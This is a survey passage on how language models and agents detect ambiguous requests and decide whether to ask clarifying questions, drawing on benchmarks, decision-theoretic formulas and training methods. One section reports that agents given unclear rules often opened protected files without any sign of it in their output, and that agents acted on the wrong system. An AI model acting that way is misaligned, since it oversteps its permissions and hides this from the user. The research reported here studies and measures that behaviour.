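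### "Quickly find a route"

Some sentences are ambiguous because a word or phrase could attach to either of two parts of the sentence, which linguists call attachment ambiguity. In the route planner example, "quickly" could describe the finding or the route, and a higher distance weight is appropriate only if it describes the route.

In "quickly find me a route", the word order suggests that "quickly" describes the finding, but people type loosely, and some who write this want a short trip. A clarifying question would annoy anyone who wanted a prompt answer. The planner could instead work out a route for each reading and show both if they differ.

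Other sentences contain no such hint. In "Find a café near a museum that opens at eight," the opening time could be the café's or the museum's. The data may resolve this ambiguity too, for instance if no museum in town opens before ten.

### Spotting an ambiguous question and answering it anyway

Su and Cardie tested whether models notice that a question is ambiguous, and whether they act on the ambiguity. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA. Annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous and 425 as clear, and had rewritten the ambiguous ones as 2,460 more specific questions, one for each reading. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities into six types, plus a category for the rest.

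| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several characters share |
| Version | Which version of one work | "Who played Annie?", with a different actress in 1982, 1999 and 2014 |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could ask for a continent, a front or a battle |
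| Semantic | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could ask for a translation or for the plant |
| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", with different dates in the US and the UK |

They tested ten models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two small Qwen models. (The text calls the Claude models version 3.5, but one results table lists them as 4.5.) In one experiment the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another they received the same questions with a request for an answer, and GPT-5 nano then checked each reply for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. These are the results for six of the models, without any supporting documents:

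| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions to which it replied with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they nearly always answered such questions without comment. Seven models asked a clarifying question for fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions, and none did so for more than about 5%. Refusals were just as rare. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing" and suspect that training rewards models for giving an answer.

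The models showed little sign of recognizing ambiguity, and it is doubtful how much they did recognize. Most called clear questions ambiguous nearly as often as they did ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, so its verdict is almost no help in telling them apart. Calling every question ambiguous would be right 57.5% of the time on this sample, and GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the ten models, was right about 64% of the time.

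Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because annotators can miss a second reading of a question. But this can't explain most of them, because GPT-4o also judged about 65% of the rewritten questions to be ambiguous, and people had written those specifically to remove the ambiguity. The models were also poor at choosing when to ask for clarification. Claude Haiku, which asked most often, did so for 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. If a developer told these models to ask whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would often ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

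The judge's labels are also inconsistent for around 8% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions. It recorded an answer in 99.5% of the replies, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, but labelled only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. Even if all the inconsistently labelled replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would still have answered more than nine in ten ambiguous questions without asking anything.

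The models also explained the ambiguity differently than people did. Among the ambiguous questions they judged correctly, nearly all the models cited identity, and to a lesser extent version, more often than the human annotators did, and scope much less often. Shared names are easy to notice, but "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" looks complete until someone considers how detailed the answer should be.

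### What retrieved passages change

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so Su and Cardie repeated all their tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. With the passages, the ten models' average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones.

They also made clarifying questions even rarer. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Four of the other models stopped asking entirely.

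In the judging experiment, the passages made most models more likely to call a question clear. With passages, GPT-4o recognized 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and 64% of the clear ones, up from 38%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, from about 62% to 63%. Su and Cardie think the models take a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several. For example, someone who asks who played Annie may get a passage about the 1982 film, which names only one of the three actresses. With passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet instead called more of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, so the effect on judgment is less uniform than the effect on asking.

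These models are all old now, but newer ones do the same. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, which compare several strategies for asking, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also tended to attempt an answer in their first reply when they had no special instructions.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

A misread question wastes more work when it goes to a deep research agent, which searches the web for many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks on questions from their own work and reworded each question until the answer satisfied them.

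In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the first lacked. It added a limit such as a period, place or population in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The three researchers shared only questions that had failed on the first attempt, so these figures describe what failed questions lack but don't measure how often questions fail.

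Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave both versions to DR Tulu, to another research agent called Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer against the complete question. These are GPT-5.4's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of the question | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
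|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.524 | 0.391 |
| Without its limits | 0.466 | 0.489 | 0.359 |
| With generic words for technical terms | 0.449 | 0.496 | 0.325 |
| With all such details removed | 0.215 | 0.377 | 0.214 |

Wen and colleagues gave DR Tulu a question about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When they removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

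Wen and colleagues found no significant change in how often the documents cited in such answers supported the claims attached to them, even with all the details removed. Checking the sources would therefore not reveal the error, and the reader would have to notice that the report is about the wrong patients.

The grading is harsh because it compares each answer with a question the agent never saw. A good general answer about the drug and bleeding would lose points for not focusing on tonsils. The fall in scores shows that the agents couldn't guess the missing details, which nobody could expect them to do. How they handled the missing details is more informative. With all the details removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, stated an assumption and continued in 8% to 33%, and gave no sign that anything was missing in 55% to 74%. When only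 the limits were missing, it asked in fewer than 2% of cases. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in at most 2% of cases even with all the details removed.

Giving no sign of a gap is sometimes right, since a general question about a drug and bleeding is legitimate. Stating an assumption didn't lead to better scores either. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated one lost more points than those that didn't. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to state assumptions on the questions with the most serious gaps, which would explain the lower scores even if the assumptions did no harm. Stating an assumption also helps in a way the scores don't measure, because the reader can see at once if the report covers the wrong patients.

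### What an unclear request costs an agent

An agent that misreads a request may act on its mistake and fail the task. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding disturbances to existing agent tests. One of these tests, τ²-bench, simulates customer service conversations in which the agent must use tools, for example to look up a flight booking. On this test, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.72 when the disturbances came from the user, and to 0.61 when they came from the tools.

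The 0.72 doesn't measure ambiguity alone, because it mixes five kinds of disturbance:

- ambiguous instructions
- contradictory instructions
- redundant information
- changes of topic
- attempts to push the limits of what the agent can do

Wang, Chen and colleagues say in their text that ambiguity caused only limited losses and that contradictions did the most damage. Their detailed results give a different impression. These are GPT-5.2's success rates with ambiguous instructions alone, in the four settings for which they list them:

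| Setting | Clean instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Retail | 73.2% | 55.2% |
| In-store services | 65.0% | 47.9% |
| Delivery | 51.0% | 53.0% |

Ambiguity lowered GPT-5.2's score by 17 to 19 points in three settings, twice the drop from the mixed disturbances on τ²-bench. In the airline and retail settings, it lowered the score more than contradictory instructions did.

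These detailed figures also have problems. GPT-5.2's retail results look like a copying error, because they match Gemini 2.5 Pro's in every column but one, where they differ by a tenth of a point. GPT-5.2's clean score for delivery is 51.0% here but 62.1% in the table for tool disturbances. The airline scores are consistent with only 48 runs, probably 12 tasks with four attempts each, so a single task can shift the result by 8 points.

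The disturbances are not typical of users either. A language model wrote them using instructions that the researchers had tuned to make a strong agent fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Their example of an ambiguous request, though, is barely ambiguous. A passenger asks how many suitcases she may bring on an upcoming flight, and the new version only leaves out that she means her own reservation. Ambiguous instructions do hurt GPT-5.2 in some settings, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

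### Unclear goals, sources and rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and much larger test, separates the kinds of gap. It starts with complete requests for 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions or scheduling a meeting. Each altered request changes only one part, making the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules either ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted every request three times in each of four harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

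For each run, they checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rules of the complete request, including those the shortened request left out.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
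| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Some of these failures were inevitable. For example, one complete request tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only says where the file is. An agent cannot tell from this that the user wants a line count. The agent should ask, but the agents never received a reply, so a run that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. Agents asked in roughly 14% of runs, averaged over the six unclear versions, and in about 27% with one of the harnesses.

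With an ambiguous context, the agents did worse even though they used more tokens, averaging 181,000 per run against 107,000 with the complete request. Huang and colleagues think part of the extra effort went into finding and comparing possible data sources.

The two versions of GPT-5.6 had the highest success rates on complete requests, but ranked fourth and fifth on average over the unclear versions, behind two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3. Results also varied from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did best on unclear requests, succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases, but all three times in only 11%.

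An unclear target is especially risky when an agent manages other people's systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding agent set-ups on 69 groups of system administration tasks based on real incidents. It varied how clearly the instruction stated the aim, the target and how far the effects could spread, while the correct safe action stayed the same. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. For example, if an administrator asks for a restart of "the payments database" and the company has a test copy and a live one, restarting the live one by mistake could disrupt service for customers.

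In AM-Bench, unclear rules interfered least with task completion but led to the most forbidden actions. The score of zero for missing rules is largely a result of the benchmark's design. In the scheduling task, the complete request forbids opening certain protected files. The version with missing rules drops the ban and even tells the agent to use any such material that seems useful, but the scoring still counts opening it as a violation.

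The version with ambiguous rules is a fairer test. It still forbids retrieving anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions present the protected files as a normal part of submitting the work. Over all 48 tasks, agents finished 72% of the runs with ambiguous rules and broke a rule in more than half of those. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked for clarification when the rules were unclear. In the scheduling task, the user would receive the requested meeting times and draft invitation, with no sign in them that the agent had opened the protected files.

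## How a model decides whether to ask

An agent that opens a protected file or writes a report about the wrong patients could often have avoided the mistake by asking one question. But few users want an assistant that asks about everything, so a model needs a way to tell which gaps in an instruction matter. Suppose someone sends a salon's booking assistant the message "Book me a haircut with Alex on Friday." The salon has two stylists called Alex, and past bookings suggest that the user means Alex Reed rather than Alex Moss. The assistant has four possible replies.

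| Reply | Example | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Alex Reed or Alex Moss?" | Reading and answering a question, even when the guess was right |
| Assume silently | "You're booked for Friday at 3." | Nothing if the guess is right, and a haircut from the wrong person if it isn't |
| Assume and say so | "I've booked Alex Reed for Friday at 3. Did you mean Alex Moss?" | Reading one more sentence, and a correction if the guess is wrong |
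| Answer for every reading | "Alex Reed is free at 3 and Alex Moss at 4:30." | Reading both answers and choosing |

Answering every possible reading of an unclear request works better for giving information than for taking actions. If a booking request could refer to either of two stylists, the assistant can list both stylists' free times, but it shouldn't book both. Such answers also get long. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had GPT-4 recommend films to simulated users who had stated only some of their preferences. Replies that covered several cases satisfied fewer preferences per film than direct recommendations did. This scoring understates how useful such replies are, because it averages over every film listed, while a real reader can skip to the case that applies.

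A clarifying question can list the possible interpretations of a request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) recommends presenting them as multiple-choice options and letting the user write in a different one. In its experiments, clarification worked poorly when the model didn't work out the possible interpretations before writing its question.

### When a question is worth its cost

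Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right, E the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of asking, all in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. If the model acts on its best guess, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c whatever the user meant. The model should therefore ask when

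c < (1 − p) × E.

Take a model that is 70% sure of its guess, with an asking cost of 1:

| Cost of an error | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 1 | Assume |

The model is equally unsure in both cases, and only the stakes differ. The choice changes from answering to asking when an error is about 3.3 times as bad as a question.

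Rearranging the formula shows that the model should act without asking only if its confidence p is above 1 − c/E. This threshold is 90% when an error is 10 times as bad as asking and 50% when it is twice as bad. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove a version of this for systems that pass doubtful cases to a person. If confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, no other rule based only on confidence has a lower average loss. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human conversation and predicts that uncertainty should prompt questions mainly when mistakes would be serious.

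The formula also explains why stating an assumption helps. Doing so leaves p unchanged but lowers E, because a user who reads "I've booked Alex Reed" can fix the booking with a short message. This works only if the user reads the message in time and the action is easy to undo.

An answer may not settle what the user wants, since the user can reply vaguely or the question can miss the point. If asking raises the chance of a right action only from p to r, it is worth doing when c < (r − p) × E, where c is the burden of asking and E is the harm from an error. Suppose an error does 10 units of harm and asking is a burden of 1 unit. A question that raises the chance from 70% to 75% prevents 0.5 units of harm on average, which is less than the burden of asking, so the model shouldn't ask it.

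Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to restart "the payments database", and the agent thinks it 70% likely that this means the live one rather than a test copy. Restarting the live database by mistake does 100 units of harm, and restarting the test copy by mistake does 2. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for restarting the live database and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for restarting the test copy. If asking counts as 1 unit of harm, the agent should ask. If asking counts as 2, the agent should restart the test copy, even though the administrator probably meant the live database.

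The drawbacks of asking vary too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention. A question about one task takes time the person could have spent on another, so an agent may do better to search for the missing detail first. Each failed search makes the next one slightly less likely to succeed, which limits how long the agent should keep looking. An agent can also work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply, so a question delays the work less than it seems to.

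### A check before every tool call

The simplest method in use involves no probabilities or penalties. Ask-when-Needed, the prompting method from Wang, Shi and colleagues, adds a step before each tool call in which the model must judge, from the request and the tool's description, whether the request contains everything the tool needs. If something is missing or looks wrong, the model should ask the user. If no tool fits, it should reply that it can't solve the request. The prompt includes worked examples for each kind of problem, and the model may not call a tool until it has all the necessary information.

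Wang and colleagues tested this on their benchmark of 200 altered requests, with eight models from 2024 and early 2025. A program played the user. It compared each question with the expected one and gave the prepared answer if the two were similar enough. Otherwise it replied that it could not provide more information. These are GPT-4o's results without and with the added check, when the model otherwise reasoned step by step:

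| Problem in the request | Asked the expected question | Made the right tool calls | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Several possible referents | 18% → 80% | 28% → 46% | 16% → 30% |
| Errors in the information | 12% → 60% | 12% → 44% | 10% → 32% |
| Beyond the tools | 10% → 92% (said it couldn't help) | – | – |

The check greatly increased the number of good questions, but far fewer of those questions led to a correct result. When information was missing, GPT-4o asked the right question in 90% of cases and finished correctly in 36%. Much of that gap is unrelated to asking, since GPT-4o gave a correct final answer to only 54% of a separate set of clear requests.

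Without the check, the reasoning model o3-mini never asked the expected question. With it, o3-mini asked that question for 78% of the requests with missing information. Even without asking, it made the right calls in 16% of those cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning ability, but a model can't work out an alarm time that the user never gave. Lucky guesses or a lenient judge seem more likely explanations.

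The check also produced unnecessary questions. GPT-4o asked about 0.5 to 0.7 per request. Gemini 1.5, using a method that explores many possible sequences of tool calls, averaged 5.3 on requests with missing information and 9.1 on those with several possible referents. A run counts as a success if the expected question comes up at any point, so a model that asks more questions has more chances to succeed.

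On 200 clear requests, the check made little difference. GPT-4o's share of correct final answers fell from 54% to 51%, DeepSeek V3's stayed at 64%, and two other models gained 4 points each. On a second set of 200 clear requests, GPT-4o chose the right tool more often (92.5%, up from 86%) but filled in the call correctly slightly less often (42.5%, down from 45%). Neither test measured how many needless questions users would have to answer. Five volunteers rated the questions 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness.

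In effect, Ask-when-Needed has the model ask only about missing required fields. This is reasonable for a missing password, because the call can't work without it. It helps less with vague words like "soon", because the model may still fill in the field. If the developer also follows OpenAI's advice to have the model return empty fields instead of invented values, the application can ask the user about each empty field.

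### Measuring how much the readings diverge

Other methods try to measure the doubt, usually with entropy, a number that describes how evenly probability is spread over several options. If the readings of a request have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...).

It is zero when one reading is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The model asks when H exceeds a set threshold.

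A program has to sample readings to get the probabilities. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), Zhang and Choi have the model write a clarifying question and then generate several answers a user might give. Another model groups answers with the same meaning, and each group's share of the answers gives its probability. In one example, the question is how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Of the simulated users, 80% meant the awards she won and 20% meant her nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", which a model had to translate, 60% meant the back of a car and 40% meant a storage box, which gives an entropy of 0.67.

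Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use several different models instead of several samples from one. Each model answers the message directly, a program groups the answers by meaning, and an entropy of 0.45 or more across the groups suggests that the message needs a question. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of an unclear request, because some messages get varied answers that would all be acceptable, and others get identical answers although something essential is missing. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the message is complete, and a further model decides when the two signals conflict. The procedure takes too much computation to run on every message, so they use it to label training data for a single model that decides in one step.

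Entropy doesn't account for the loss an error causes. In the earlier example, readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61 whether the loss is 10 or 2. The model therefore asks in both cases if the threshold is 0.45, and assumes a reading in both if it is 0.65. No threshold makes it ask only when the loss is 10.

A fixed threshold therefore suits only one level of stakes. With two readings and natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.45 means the best guess has a probability of about 0.83. By the cost formula, that is the right cut-off when an error is about six times as bad as a question. The same threshold would make a model ask too often when choosing background music and too rarely when transferring money.

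When a request has three or more possible readings, entropy can misrank which requests most need a question. A request whose readings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.64, while one with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. If all errors are equally bad, the second request needs a question more, because the model's best guess is more likely to be wrong.

### Simulating what an answer would change

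Several methods from 2026 account for the stakes again by estimating the value of information, a measure from decision theory. This value is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. A question is worth asking if the value exceeds the penalty for asking. With the numbers from the earlier example, an answer that settles the matter is worth 3 when the penalty for an error is 10 and 0.6 when it is 2, which leads back to the basic rule. The calculation also works for answers that settle only part of the matter and for errors of different sizes.

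In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want and proposes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each possible answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and works out how good the best action would then be. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

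Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the guessing games, identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. Across the four domains and several penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the mixed guessing task, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The researchers set the points in these games, so the method was given exact values for how much a wrong diagnosis mattered. An assistant that books haircuts and pays bills would have to estimate how much its own mistakes matter, which the guessing games don't test.

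Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also account for users correcting wrong answers unprompted. If a correction takes the user as much effort as a reply to a question, then E equals c in the basic rule, and asking first never saves effort. Acting on a guess that is 70% likely to be right requires 0.3 corrections on average, while asking requires a reply every time.

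The REVOIR method keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, written in plain language and weighted by how well each fits the conversation. It simulates how the user would answer a question and how the user would correct an immediate reply, then asks or replies depending on which has the better expected outcome. In tests on AmbigQA questions with a language model as the simulated user, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method. With GPT-5.4 mini and no corrections, an entropy threshold and a related method based on information gain came close to REVOIR in correctness but used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

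In simulated cooking tasks, the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

In the main comparison on AmbigQA questions, asking carried no penalty unless the question ran over 100 words or the reply over 50, so we can learn little from the results about users who resent any interruption. The penalty was also very low in the cooking tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the penalty with a small Llama model, and REVOIR beat the other methods at most penalty levels. Its estimates cover only the next question, and they come from the same language model that would otherwise have guessed, so they give no weight to a reading the model never generates.

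Letting the model reason for longer doesn't replace this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions and its answers improved little. They think the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer rather than deciding whether a question would help. This fits the earlier finding that models often call a question ambiguous and then answer it without asking for clarification.

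### Why training favours an immediate answer

Chatbots learn much of their style from ratings. People compare possible replies to a message, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Herlihy and colleagues argue that this teaches models not to ask clarifying questions. A rater usually sees one reply and not the rest of the conversation, so a question looks incomplete, while a confident answer looks helpful even if it rests on a wrong assumption. Raters also didn't write the messages, so they may not notice the wrong assumption.

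Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", each about a different film (1982, 1999 or 2014). If the model immediately answers for the 1982 film, it satisfies one of them. If it asks "Which film?", it satisfies none of them yet, so asking scores lower when each reply is rated on its own. But if the conversation continues and the model knows all three casts, asking lets it satisfy all three people.

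In Herlihy and colleagues' film experiment, the benefit of asking was delayed. A clarifying question scored nothing in the first turn because it recommended no films, but it did much better than the other replies after the second, especially when the request contained very little detail. The simulated users always answered truthfully and never gave up on the conversation. A simple instruction to ask only about important factors the user hadn't specified also improved GPT-4's recommendations for requests with very little detail.

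Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed how responses are rated for training. They took questions with several known answers and simulated one user for each answer. Each simulated user replied to every candidate clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. An immediate answer was scored the same way and won ties, which discourages needless questions. The models were then trained on these preferences.

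The table shows three small models' scores on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The scores, out of 100, measure how much each model's answers overlap with the expected ones.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, with added training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
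| Always asks, with added training on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with training on simulated later turns | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

Training on simulated later turns scored 4 to 6 points higher than training on ratings of single replies in every model, so it teaches models to ask better questions. The models were much less successful at learning when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that chose whether to ask did so in 56% of cases and scored 24.3, while picking the same number of cases at random would have scored 23.4. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognizing when its immediate answer to a clear question would be right, at 61.9% compared with 55.4%.

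Part of the gain from asking may also be unrelated to ambiguity. Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions that annotators had marked as clear. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But GPT-4, which simulated the user, was given the right answer before it wrote its reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can still give a strong hint.

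*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) separates the two skills by giving each its own reward. One reward concerns whether to ask at all. The other grades each question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of a model to find the right answer:

reward = log(probability of the right answer with the reply) − log(probability without it).

A reply that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a reward of about 0.69, and a reply that changes nothing gives zero. Because the grading copy never changes, the reward for a given question stays the same while the trained model improves. In the paper's example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later taxes), and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. Asking which year the user means would earn a high reward, while asking about the currency would earn almost none.

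### Practice on requests with details removed

Training data for tool calls is easy to make from complete requests and their correct calls, because these already show what the user wanted. In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 delete one or more details from such requests or replace them with something more general, so an order for fried chicken might become an order for food. The original detail is then the correct answer to the question the model should ask. This produced 3,684 requests, for which GPT-4 also wrote practice conversations.

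The researchers put deliberate mistakes into 1,565 of the conversations, such as asking for something the user had already said, and followed each with a correction. They then trained Llama 2 7B on this data. The model saw the mistakes but was trained to reproduce only the corrections. They tested it with simulated users of six personality types.

| Model | Missing details recovered | Correct calls and fields | Missing details recovered, new tools | Correct calls and fields, new tools |
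|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 69.1% | 1.8% | 57.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with ASKTOACT | 79.5% | 73.4% | 66.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 76.7% | 61.3% | 66.0% |

The trained model came close to GPT-4o on the kinds of tools used in its training. On unfamiliar kinds, it recovered slightly more of the missing details than GPT-4o but was clearly worse at writing the tool calls. Training most improved the small model's ability to produce usable calls.

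Practice with mistakes had mixed effects. In a test on 100 requests, the share of missing details that the model never clarified fell from 34% to 27%, and questions about things the user had already said became slightly less common. But vague questions rose from 7% to 15% of turns, and irrelevant ones from 8% to 12%.

The data is biased toward asking, which is hard to see in these scores. Only 296 of the 3,684 requests (8%) were complete, so asking was correct in nearly every practice conversation. The training also treated each deleted detail as something the user cared about. A person who orders food without naming a delivery service may be happy with any of them, but the training gives the model no reason to consider that.

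### Confidence thresholds and typos

A threshold for asking works well only if the model's probability estimates are accurate. If a model assigns 95% confidence to interpretations that are right 70% of the time, and the penalty for an error is 10, the formula gives an expected penalty for acting of 0.5 instead of 3, so the model can fail to ask when it should.

Brom and Weigang measured this on models that read short commands to a voice assistant, chose what the user wanted from five options, and attached a probability to each option. The system acted alone when the model's confidence was high enough and passed the other commands to a person. If an error counts as ten times as bad as a review, the formula gives a threshold of 90%. At that threshold, the average loss per Portuguese command, measured in reviews, was 0.25 for Jev 1.13, a commercial model whose probabilities were fairly well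 calibrated. It was 0.99 for Laya, an open model that was overconfident and less accurate, compared with 1 for sending every command to a person. Adjusting Laya's probabilities to match how often it was right reduced its loss to 0.79.

Builders often choose a threshold by testing on sample messages, for instance the lowest one at which 95% of the decisions the system makes alone are right. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text, then applied them to the same kind of commands with typos in a tenth of the words, missing punctuation and accents, and no capital letters. They repeated this with 1,000 different samples of clean commands.

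| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that missed the 95% target, clean | Thresholds that missed it, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya with extra training, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya with extra training, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

A drop in accuracy of one to three percentage points made most of the thresholds miss their targets. If a model is right 97% of the time on clean text, a threshold set for 95% accuracy can accept nearly all of its answers. Once noise lowers the model's accuracy to 94%, the same threshold accepts too many errors.

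High confidence on the clean text doesn't protect a model from typos either. Brom and Weigang had a program search for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese commands. A single typo changed the decision of a Laya model with extra training on 27.5% of the commands. For the decisions that flipped after one or more typos, the model's median confidence on the clean text had been 99.99%.

Whether the system asks about a misread request depends on how confident the model is in its wrong decision. The model classified "open temperature" as a weather request with 99.9% confidence, but "open temprature" as a request to play music with 33% confidence. With a 90% threshold, the system could ask the user about the misspelled request. But when a Portuguese user's question about a cat groomer contained "exiate" instead of "existe" ("is there"), the model classified it as a request to play a game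 with 92% confidence, so the system would start the game without asking.

The usual method picks a threshold that just reaches 95% on the sample, so even on clean text it often falls short on new messages. In Brom and Weigang's tests, this method failed to meet its target reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence for it, met the target in all 190, but the system then decided fewer cases on its own. The stricter method also failed on noisy text, because its guarantee holds only for messages like those in the sample.

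The remedy is to choose the threshold using messages as people type them, including typos. Extra training on noisy text also helped, raising Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6% with no measurable harm on clean text, where accuracy was 96.4%.

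## What clarifying questions gain and cost

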